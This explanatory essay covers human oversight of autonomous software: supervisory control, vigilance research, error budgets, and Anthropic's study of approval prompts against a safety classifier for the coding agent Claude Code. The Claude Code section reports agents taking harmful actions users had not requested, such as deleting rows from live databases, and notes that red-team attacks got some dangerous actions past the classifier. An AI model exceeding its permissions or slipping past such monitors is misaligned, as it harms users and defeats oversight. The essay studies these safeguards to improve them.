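# What human oversight of deployed autonomous software consists of in practice

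## What does it mean to oversee software that runs on its own?

Human oversight of autonomous software is the work people do to keep a program's behaviour acceptable. Software counts as autonomous here if it chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, and as deployed once it has left testing and acts on real customers, passengers or money. Examples include aircraft autopilots, share-trading programs, driverless cars and AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them plan and carry out tasks. Much routine software also qualifies, such as programs that block suspicious card payments or add servers to a website when traffic rises.

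Engineers working on power stations, aircraft and undersea robots have written about "supervisory control" since the 1960s. Lawmakers and standards bodies later asked for "human oversight", often without saying what would satisfy them. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize the European Union's AI Act and the American and OECD guidance for relying on the term while leaving its meaning vague. What the law requires is also closely tied to who is responsible when supervision fails.

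### A refund service, from release to repair

An imaginary online clothes shop gets about 1,000 refund requests a day. The customer-service manager decides that a program may pay refunds of up to £100 by itself, provided the customer asked within 30 days and the courier has recorded the parcel as returned. Anything larger goes to a clerk. Two programmers turn this policy into code, run it on last year's requests and compare the results with the clerks' decisions. They fix what looks wrong, and an engineer releases the service on a Monday.

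The software runs for seven weeks. On a typical day it handles 900 requests alone and passes 100 to the clerks, who approve or refuse each one. Nobody looks at the 900 individually. A team lead glances at a chart of daily totals most mornings, and a programmer has set an alarm for any hour in which payments exceed three times the usual figure.

Then the courier renumbers its tracking codes, and the code for "parcel returned" now means "return label printed". Customers print labels days before they post anything, so a few thousand refund requests are open for parcels that have not arrived. At half past one in the morning the service starts paying them, as programmed. At two the alarm wakes the engineer on call for faults that week, who sees a spike with no obvious cause and at ten past two switches off automatic payment, so that every request now waits for a clerk. By then the service has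 paid out 600 refunds, worth about £24,000. Finding the cause takes until four.

In the morning a programmer corrects the line that reads the courier's code, adds a check that the warehouse has scanned the parcel, tests the change and releases it. A finance clerk reviews the 600 payments. Most of those customers send the clothes back within a fortnight, and the shop writes to the rest. A week later the manager and the engineers meet, lower the alarm's threshold and ask the courier to notify them of any future change to its codes.

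One common view is that the oversight here happened in the small hours, when somebody noticed trouble and stopped it. On this view, oversight is monitoring and intervention, meaning that people watch the software while it runs and stop, override or redirect it when they must. This view has a strong case because no programmer had foreseen the courier's change, and with nobody on call the service would have kept paying until the office opened.

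The rival answer is that oversight is mostly specifying what the software may do, programming it, and correcting it afterwards (maintenance). The engineer could stop the refunds but could not correct them just by watching, so a programmer did that. Someone also had to write the alarm beforehand. No single mistaken payment exceeded £100 because a manager had set that limit weeks earlier.

A company that equates oversight with watching will hire more watchers and give them better screens, while one that equates it with upkeep will spend the money on tests, repairs and the time of people who understand the code. The definition also affects who can oversee the software. If the shop had bought its refund service from another firm, its staff could have watched the service and switched it off, but only the developer, the firm that builds and updates the software, could have corrected it. The shop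 would be a deployer, which uses the software and often cannot change it.

### Sheridan's six functions

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, did much to work out what a human supervisor of a machine does. The idea began as an analogy with an ordinary boss. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describes a supervisor who gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and send back a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense, the computer also "closes the loop" by itself: it senses, acts, senses the effect and acts again, under a blanket authorisation from a person who adjusts it only now and then. The refund service meets that description because it reads the order and the courier's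 record, pays, and moves on to the next request.

In *Automation*, a short undated text, Sheridan divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience, all of which occur in the shop.

| Function | What happens in the shop | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing which refunds the program may pay, and the £100 limit | Customer-service manager | Weeks before release |
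| Programming | Turning the policy into code; later, correcting the code | Programmers | Before release, and the morning after the fault |
| Monitoring | Looking at the chart of totals; answering the alarm | Team lead, on-call engineer | During operation |
| Diagnosing | Tracing the spike to the courier's new codes | On-call engineer | Ten past two until four |
| Intervening | Switching off automatic payment | On-call engineer | Ten past two |
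| Learning | Lowering the alarm's threshold, asking the courier for notice | Manager and engineers | A week later |

Watching is one of six oversight functions, so oversight involves more than a person in front of a screen. But a list of functions does not show how many hours each one takes or how much harm it prevents, and an operator in a power station may spend nearly a whole shift monitoring. How well an operator can stay attentive for that long when the system rarely fails is a separate question.

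The 1984 report defines each function in an earlier version of the list, which has five functions instead of six and no separate entry for diagnosing. Monitoring includes adjusting "set points", the target values that an automatic controller tries to hold, like the temperature on a thermostat. Intervening includes interrupting the automatic process for maintenance or repair. An operator who adjusts a setting while watching is therefore already doing some upkeep, so Sheridan's functions don't divide neatly into watching and fixing.

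Sheridan and Hennessy also describe how soon each function affects the others. Monitoring and small adjustments feed into each other at very short intervals. Intervening leads to new instructions for the computer after a longer delay, and learning changes the plan after a longer one still. In the shop, these delays are minutes, a night and a week. Over that week, the work passes from the on-call engineer to the programmers and then to the manager, whereas the operator Sheridan had in mind, in a control room or a cockpit, might do most of it alone.

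In Sheridan's scheme, "programming" means putting a plan into the computer by telling it what to do automatically and when to stop. A pilot who keys a route into a flight computer is programming in this sense. The engineers who designed that computer are not supervisors in the scheme, and the 1984 report treats them separately, as designers. In the shop, changing the limit from £100 to £80 is clearly programming in Sheridan's sense. Rewriting how the service interprets a courier's message is closer to redesigning the machine, and the table stretches the category to include it. Anyone who cites the six functions as proof that oversight is mainly software development also stretches the category.

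### Mindell on judgment exercised in advance

David Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) focuses on the designers whom Sheridan leaves outside the control room. Mindell, a historian of technology at MIT who also built navigation equipment for deep-sea robots, follows people who work with automated machines in the ocean, in the air and in space. He defines autonomy as a "human-designed means" of turning sensor data about the surroundings into purposeful plans and actions. "Human-designed" is the important part because, as Mindell told an audience at Google in October 2015, programming puts human intentions, and a human view of the world, into software that runs later.

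Mindell asks where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when they are doing it. These questions are therefore a better place to start than whether a person or a machine is in control. The question of when matters most. A spacecraft that lands "automatically" on Mars can equally be described as landing under the control of programmers who gave it instructions months or years before. Mindell concedes that this may require a revised notion of control. On this argument, automation moves human judgment from the moment of operation to earlier design work.

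The book's opening case shows how serious the consequences of such a judgment can be. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The flight computers disengaged and handed the aircraft to two surprised pilots, who lost control of it after about a minute. More than two hundred people died. Mindell points out that the computers could have kept flying the aircraft without airspeed data, but their programmers had decided that they should not. In the Google talk, he said the system could have used its internal model of flight to hold the aircraft steady, or brought it down to a safer altitude, while the crew worked out what had happened. On this account, the crash involved the programmers' decisions years earlier as well as the pilots' decisions in the cockpit.

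The refund service went wrong in the same way. Somebody had decided that a certain courier code meant "returned", which was correct at the time.

Mindell's book advises having people present during operation as well as for upkeep, because designers cannot foresee everything. In a 2015 IEEE Spectrum interview, *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, Mindell describes full autonomy as the idea that engineers have understood the task and its surroundings completely before the trip begins. A car with no stop button would embody that idea. Mindell thinks the idea is false because the person in the car can see things the engineers could not.

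Mindell counts 30 to 40 cases in which engineers planned for full autonomy and then added human control once the machine left the laboratory. Planners of the US Air Force's Predator drones, for example, imagined aircraft that would fly without human help, but the drones ended up needing hundreds of people to operate them, as Mindell recalls in MIT News' *Q&A* (2017). James Kinsey, an engineer at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, meant to give undersea vehicles enough autonomy to find hydrothermal vents by themselves. He gave up much of that plan when he saw how many assumptions about the ocean it required, and how hard it was for people on the ship to tell whether a vehicle had made a decision or malfunctioned.

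Cases like these establish a pattern up to 2015, in settings where a mistake could lose a very expensive machine, but they do not establish a general rule. MIT News' *Robots and us* (2015) reports Mindell's prediction that the fully driverless car would not be the most successful model. Cars with an empty driver's seat now carry paying passengers, which weakens that prediction but not the claim about timing, since those cars still act on decisions that people made earlier.

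A more serious difficulty is whether setting limits in advance amounts to control. *Our Robots, Ourselves* holds that even software whose actions nobody could have predicted acts within limits its creators imposed. That is true, but the software that issued the 600 mistaken refunds also acted within such limits, and nobody would say that the shop's programmers had those payments under control at two in the morning. Programmers' intentions, once written into code, cannot adjust to new information. The argument is better at explaining where human decisions enter a system than at assuring us that those decisions will still be good when the software acts on them.

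### Control and oversight

Mindell asks when people act, and Manheim and Homewood use that timing to define their terms. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work that happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to do better next time. "Supervision" covers both. They draw partly on research into company boards, where control means being able to start, limit or end an action, and overseeing means monitoring what other people do.

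In the shop, the £100 limit in the code and the engineer's use of the off switch are both control. The finance clerk who reviews the 600 payments afterwards is doing oversight. The alarm is also oversight, of a kind that Manheim and Homewood call passive because nobody is involved until it goes off. They insist that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control behind it. In this case, without the off switch, the engineer would have known about the payments but been unable to stop them.

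The programmer's repair is harder to classify as oversight or control. The programmer made it in response to the failure, but its purpose is to prevent the next one. Manheim and Homewood treat later modifications of this sort as the result of an oversight decision. The corrected code then serves as control, so upkeep involves both.

Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the line between control and oversight can move. Their example is an automated production line with a person at the end who rejects bad items. If the factory is described as two parts, the inspector oversees the machinery after it has done its work. If it is described as one system, the inspector is a component of it and exercises control before anything reaches a customer. The factory is the same either way, and they say managers have to decide which description to adopt and then document it. The distinction is useful for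 stopping a company from presenting an annual audit as though it could prevent an accident. But in a running software service, the same few people prevent, detect and repair problems within a single night, so from here on "oversight" covers both categories, and "supervision" means the same thing.

Oversight depends on somebody being able to tell that a failure has occurred. Where nothing better exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage by detection by remediation as a rough measure. Suppose the shop's checks apply to 80 per cent of its possible faults, catch half of those, and come early enough for staff to put right three-quarters of what they catch. Then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 gives 0.3, so seven faults in ten do lasting damage, even though no single figure looks terrible. Coverage is the easiest of the three to overlook. The shop's alarm goes off when there are too many payments,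 so a fault that wrongly refused refunds would never trigger it, and the shop would find out from angry customers.

### In the loop and on the loop

Two other phrases are common in writing on the subject. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens. A human "on the loop" monitors the software while it acts by itself, and can intervene. The shop's clerks are in the loop for refunds above £100, and the shop would probably say that its team lead and on-call engineer are on the loop for smaller ones.

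The phrases correspond roughly to part of a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978, in a study of remotely operated underwater robots. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints the shortened version that most engineers know. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is a human in the loop. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts and must then report what it did. Both are forms of a human on the loop. At level 9 the computer informs the human only if it decides to. This closely describes the shop at night, when the engineer is asleep and learns of a problem only if it meets the software's own test. Many arrangements called "on the loop" are actually at this level.

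Johnson and colleagues criticize the scale. They point out that Sheridan and Verplank designed it for a single elementary step in a decision, but later researchers applied it to whole systems. They argue that autonomy is a relation between a machine and a particular task, and that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The refund service is consistent with their argument. It works at level 5 for a £150 coat and near level 9 for a £30 shirt, and it has no role in setting the refund policy.

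Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that they exercise judgment. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person's only job is to approve what a computer has already determined, which gives an automated process a veneer of human involvement. A clerk with 100 requests to clear before lunch may be in that position. On-the-loop supervision works only if a person can understand what is happening and act before the harm is done. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for that. Changes that a language model makes to a complicated program may be slow enough to watch, but the person watching may still not understand their effects, since even the program's own developers often cannot tell what a change will do.

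Both phrases describe a person's role in overseeing a single action at about the time it happens. Manheim and Homewood also list a human "after the loop", which describes the finance clerk reviewing the 600 payments. None of the three terms fits the programmer who corrected the tracking code and so changed every refund the service would pay from then on.

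## How well can people watch a system that rarely fails?

A person who monitors software from "on the loop" can help only if they notice that something has gone wrong. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the Second World War, when British aircrews used airborne radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar operators were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on alertness in tank crews. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why.

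### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth's laboratory version of the job, published in 1948, was very dull. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like a clock hand, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred moves, it skipped a step, and the volunteer had to report it. Some volunteers watched for two hours, some for one, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

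Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent over the first half-hour and then more gradually for the rest of a two-hour session. Volunteers who took the break recovered completely. In another version, volunteers had to wait for telephone instructions while watching the clock. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the only call came, after an hour, and encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth also told some volunteers to expect more skips while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone", but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, treats the call as a helpful interruption, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

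Psychologists call this fall in detections the vigilance decrement. Across many tasks, it is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Its size varies. The review reproduces results from three laboratories that gave watchers about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85 per cent to 75 per cent, and in the other two they fell from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50. A good software service produces far fewer signals than that, and people detect signals less accurately when they are rarer.

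Researchers disagree about whether people at work behave like volunteers in a laboratory. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding studies in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. They accept that laboratory findings don't always carry over, and that experienced operators can partly compensate by knowing the situation and the procedures. Their claim is strongest for long, passive jobs in which the thing to be noticed is rare. Someone who watched a chart of refunds for a whole shift would have that sort of job, unlike the team lead who looks at it for a minute each morning.

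### Watching while doing something else

Most people who oversee software have other work to do at the same time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how this affects monitoring. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

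The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed constant at a high or low level for some volunteers and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the changing one. When volunteers had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

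The researchers called the effect "complacency", which makes it sound like a character fault. A kinder reading is that people put their attention where it seems useful. Two tasks had to be done by hand, while the third ran automatically and seemed predictable. Paying less attention to the third task was sensible until the automated routine missed something. The routine doesn't have to be good for this to happen, since some people in the constant group had one that was consistently poor. The consequences can be much worse outside the laboratory. In 2018 the safety driver of an Uber test car was looking away from the road shortly before the car killed a pedestrian.

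The good result for people who only monitored seems to conflict with Mackworth's result. This may be because each session lasted half an hour, so the volunteers stopped at about the point where Mackworth's volunteers had lost much of their accuracy. If so, a company can get good monitoring from a person who does nothing else and works in short stints. That is expensive, and few companies will pay for it when the software almost never fails.

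### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

A person who notices a failure still has to respond to it, and automation makes that harder too. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs a process and an operator takes over in abnormal conditions.

The argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to replace them with automation. Designers make mistakes too, and those mistakes are a major source of trouble in operation. The designer also can't automate everything, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. Usually the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

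Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, but after a long period of only watching, may overshoot and make it oscillate as an inexperienced operator would. The operator's knowledge of the plant fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

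The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer in a hurry has no time to do this. By then something unusual has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal despite having less. The two pilots of Air France flight 447 were in that position when they had to take over from the computers.

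Bainbridge argued that it isn't enough for the operator to watch the system and call an expert when necessary. The expert will be out of practice too, and nobody can pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

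When a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgment wasn't good enough for it, human judgment is also a poor test of the results. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the operator sees nothing unusual until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

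Bainbridge supported the argument with other people's studies and examples from industry, but one part of it goes too far. In the laboratory studies, watchers detected fewer signals after half an hour, but they were far from missing them all. The argument also matters less where people can stop a system with little loss. The engineer at the clothes shop could switch off automatic refunds without knowing how to process 900 of them by hand. Bainbridge made the same exception, and recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and causes little loss. An aircraft in flight meets neither condition.

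### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task. The person looks for cues that something is wrong and steps in once the evidence seems strong enough. The four possible outcomes are catching a real problem (a hit), overlooking one (a miss), raising a false alarm, and correctly leaving things alone when there is no problem.

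A person can score badly for different reasons. Suppose that every command a program wants to run has a score for how alarming it looks. Dangerous commands tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of dangerous and harmless commands, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the score at which the person objects. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, then

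d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell danger from safety at all. Somebody with a strict criterion, who objects only when very sure, will miss a lot of dangers even with good sensitivity.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people on a long watch become worse at telling signals apart or just more reluctant to report them. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal but could tell signals apart as well as before. In the same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity itself fell. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly supports Broadbent and Gregory, and concludes that sensitivity truly falls only in demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or very fast events. *The vigilance decrement* raises the simpler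 possibility that people stop looking for a while because they daydream, glance away or fall asleep, and so report nothing.

The remedy depends on why a person fails to report a problem. A clearer display helps someone who can't tell danger from safety, but someone who has looked away won't see it and needs an audible alarm. Someone who sees the problem but hesitates to report it may need a manager who doesn't complain about false alarms.

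Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the right information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. At the clothes shop, the team lead's chart showed how much money the service had paid out but not whether the parcels had arrived, so even perfect attention to it would not have revealed that a £30 refund was a mistake. The alarm alerted the engineer to the spike, but the engineer still had to judge whether a fault or a busy night had caused it.

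### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

Answering an approval prompt should be easier than watching a screen, because the software pauses until the person responds, so they can't miss the moment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment on how well people use these prompts. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. The experiment tested whether users who approve each command are safer than users who leave the decision to a classifier, a second program that blocks commands it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

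Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6 per cent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The classifier stopped 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, so a person checking behind it would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

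Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. This resembles the decline Mackworth found, but it can't account for most of the failure, because testers were already approving five out of six dangerous commands when they had hardly started. They were also busy with coding, like the volunteers who had an aircraft to fly, and nearly every earlier prompt had been harmless, so they had reason to expect the same of the next one.

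The experiment has limits. The testers worked in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and a developer who could lose a live customer database might read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people at different points rather than tracking one person's fatigue. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, and false alarms need a separate check.

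Anthropic's figures from real use point the same way. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By itself this proves little, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely disagreements about design and have nothing to do with danger. Still, the same people who wave commands through are evidently willing to say no when the question is a larger one and comes less often. (Many developers go further and switch some of the prompts off.)

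Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

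The classifier also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, attacked it with invented dangerous actions, and it still missed 7 per cent of them after improvements. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user therefore gets the cases the automatic system couldn't settle, much as Bainbridge described.

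### Ten dangers in 10,000 prompts

A reviewer's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of prompts that are dangerous. Nobody knows the true rate for approval prompts, but if 10 in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected 3 per cent of all prompts, like the average Claude Code user, would reject 300 of those 10,000. If the reviewer caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous prompts, like the testers, one or two of the 300 rejections would stop something dangerous, and the other eight or nine dangerous prompts would be approved.

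For the classifier, a false-alarm rate comes from an earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Combining that with the 89 per cent from the experiment gives this comparison:

| Out of 10,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous | Human reviewer | Classifier |
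|---|---|---|
| Dangers stopped | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 299 | 40 |
| Refusals for each danger stopped | 220 | 5.5 |

The classifier's column is approximate because it combines results from two tests of different versions. The earlier version missed slightly more real dangers, 17 per cent of a small set of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. At that rate the classifier would stop 8.3 dangers instead of 8.9, which barely changes the result.

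A stricter reviewer would catch more dangerous commands, but would also refuse many more safe ones unless they got better at recognising danger. The formula for d′ gives a rough estimate of the number of refusals. A hit rate of 13.6 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent makes d′ about 0.8, against 3.6 to 3.9 for the classifier. With a d′ of 0.8, the reviewer would have to refuse about 2,200 of the 10,000 prompts to catch half of the dangers, and about 6,700 to match the classifier's 89 per cent. Nobody could work with that many refusals. The reviewer's true sensitivity may be higher, because the hit rate comes from testers and the false-alarm rate from ordinary users, who sometimes refuse a command for reasons other than danger.

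The classifier's refusals are also less reliable when dangerous prompts are rare. If only one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, it would still refuse 40 harmless prompts in every 10,000, and would make about 46 refusals for each dangerous prompt it stopped. *Humans and Automation* attributes many false alarms to designers who ignored how often the danger occurs (the base rate) when they decided how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. People who get too many false alarms start to ignore the system.

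### Better displays, fewer alarms and practice

Engineers who design control rooms can fairly reply that most of these results come from dull tasks with poor displays, and that people do better when the job is well designed. Anthropic compared its classifier with people answering Claude Code's ordinary prompts, so the 13.6 per cent figure doesn't measure how they would do with better prompts.

The best evidence is for breaks. Half an hour's rest restored Mackworth's volunteers completely. In a 1958 experiment, Jenkins interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, which markedly reduced the decline in their detections and response speed. Feedback on performance can also reduce or remove the decline. Both measures cost little, but Sharpe and colleagues find no agreed standard based on this research for how long anyone should monitor without a break.

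Better displays also help. People detect more signals when the signals are stronger, last longer (up to about four seconds), or can be both seen and heard. In one study, making the sounds louder halfway through a watch raised detections for the rest of the session. But an approval prompt already stops the work and waits for an answer, so making it more noticeable would probably not help much. A clearer description of what a command will destroy could help the user interpret the prompt.

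Cutting the number of alarms may help more with approval prompts. People detect signals more accurately when signals make up a larger share of what they see, although they also raise more false alarms. In the example above, the classifier blocks about 49 prompts, of which about 9 are dangerous. Someone who reviewed only those 49 would meet a real danger about once in every five or six prompts, instead of once in a thousand. That seems a much better use of a reviewer, but they would never see the one danger the classifier missed. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This also keeps the number of reviews small, and it would work best if those reviews resembled the plans that users reject 39 per cent of the time. A company can easily undermine this arrangement with productivity targets that reward people for accepting an AI system's output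 quickly, a risk that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

The effects of practice are more mixed. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognise a signal almost without effort, and the trainees' performance then held steady through a whole watch. People who train with frequent signals also do better later, even when the signals become rare. But experienced lifeguards still get worse as they watch, and so do experienced meditators, who have practised controlling their attention. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil substantially reduce the decline but don't eliminate it.

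Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skill at taking over by running the process by hand for a short time each shift, or by using a simulator if that was impossible. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice at solving unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to step in, may need the most spending on training.

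## How do software teams keep a running service under control?

The people who run large online services usually leave the monitoring to a program, which alerts an engineer only when a measurement crosses a threshold. Bainbridge had recommended the same arrangement for industrial plants.

Over 20 years ago, Google began assigning software engineers to keep Search and its other services running, and called the work site reliability engineering. Many other companies have followed the methods its engineers described in two books, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) and *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018). Google's computing power has grown more than 1,000-fold over the two decades, and *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* reports that the company now spends far less effort on each server.

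### Deciding how much failure to allow

Engineers first choose an indicator of how well the service is working for its customers, usually the share of requests it handles properly. They then set a target for that share over a fixed period, such as 99.9 per cent over 30 days. The target is usually called a "service level objective", or SLO, and the amount of failure it permits is the error budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9 per cent target leaves a budget of 43.2 minutes of complete failure. Failing 1 per cent of requests for three days would also use up the whole budget.

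Teams set out in a written policy what happens when the budget runs out. *SLI, SLO, SLA, and Error Budgets*, part of an online engineering handbook, summarises Google's version. While some budget remains, programmers release changes as usual. Once it is gone, they stop all changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. They must also write a review of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, which is about nine minutes of complete failure for a service with a 99.9 per cent target. Because the policy is agreed in advance, people who want new features and people who want fewer faults don't have to argue about what to do after every outage.

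The clothes shop could adopt all of this and still miss its fault. With about 30,000 refund requests in 30 days, a 99.9 per cent target would allow 30 failures. But a programmer would probably count a refund as successful if the payment went through. All 600 mistaken payments went through, so the indicator would have recorded no failures that night. To catch the fault, somebody would have had to think beforehand of an indicator that compared refunds with the parcels the warehouse had scanned.

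Google has collected complaints to try to catch failures that nobody thought to measure. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, 2026), an account of Google's current practice, describes Detectr, which uses a language model to sort social media posts, forum messages and support requests into likely outages. For many outages, it was the main way that engineers found out. However, this method detects a fault only after customers have experienced it, and only if it bothers them enough to complain. A customer who receives a refund for a coat before sending it back may not complain.

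In a December 2024 article published by USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers explain that error budgets worked well for fairly simple web services but not for privacy breaches or lost data. The acceptable number of those failures is zero, so an alarm that goes off after the first one is too late.

### Setting the alarm

An alarm that goes off whenever the service falls below its target would be nearly useless. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes one that goes off when at least 0.1 per cent of requests have failed over the past ten minutes. It could go off 144 times a day, every day, while the service still met its monthly target, because each ten-minute lapse uses up only about 0.02 per cent of the month's allowed failures.

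Google's engineers instead measure the burn rate, which is how fast the service is using its budget compared with the rate that would use exactly all of it in 30 days. Since 30 days contain 720 hours,

share of budget used = burn rate × hours ÷ 720.

With a 99.9 per cent target, a burn rate of 14.4 means that 1.44 per cent of requests are failing. One hour at that rate uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2 per cent, of the budget. The whole budget would be gone in 50 hours, which is urgent enough to wake somebody.

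One threshold is not enough. An alarm set at a burn rate of 36 would stay silent at 35, even though the month's budget would then last less than 21 hours. Google therefore suggests three as a starting point:

| Burn rate | Requests failing, with a 99.9% target | Measured over | Budget used in that time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1.44% | 1 hour | 2% | Summon an engineer at once |
| 6 | 0.6% | 6 hours | 5% | Summon an engineer at once |
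| 1 | 0.1% | 3 days | 10% | Leave a ticket for the next working day |

A severe fault triggers the alarm sooner than a mild one. If every request failed, the average failure rate over the past hour would pass 1.44 per cent after about 52 seconds. The urgent one-hour alarm also checks the last five minutes, so it stops soon after the service recovers instead of sounding for an hour.

Choosing these numbers means balancing missed problems against false alarms, as a human watcher also does when deciding when to object. The program has the advantage of applying the same criterion at all hours.

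This calculation works poorly for services with few requests. If a service gets ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9 per cent of a month's budget and wakes the engineer, perhaps over a brief network fault. At the clothes shop, one failure out of a permitted 30 would use 3.3 per cent, also enough to trigger the one-hour alarm. Engineers can send artificial requests to get a steadier measurement, monitor several small services as one, or accept a lower target.

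With a very strict target, such as 99.999 per cent, a complete outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds. No on-call engineer could respond in that time, and many monitoring systems don't even take measurements that often. At this level of reliability, nearly all the control comes from work that people do before a fault occurs. Google advises designing the service so that complete outages almost never happen, for example by giving each change to 1 per cent of users first. A fault that affects only those users would take 43 minutes to use up the same budget.

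### The engineer on call

An urgent alarm "pages" the on-call engineer, usually through a phone. Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018) reports that Google had two standard response times, five minutes and 30 minutes. An engineer with 30 minutes can go out to dinner with a laptop, while one with five can get to the laundry room and back. The response time also affects customers. If a service with a 99.9 per cent availability target fails completely, a five-minute wait uses 12 per cent of the downtime allowed for the month, and a 30-minute wait uses 69 per cent.

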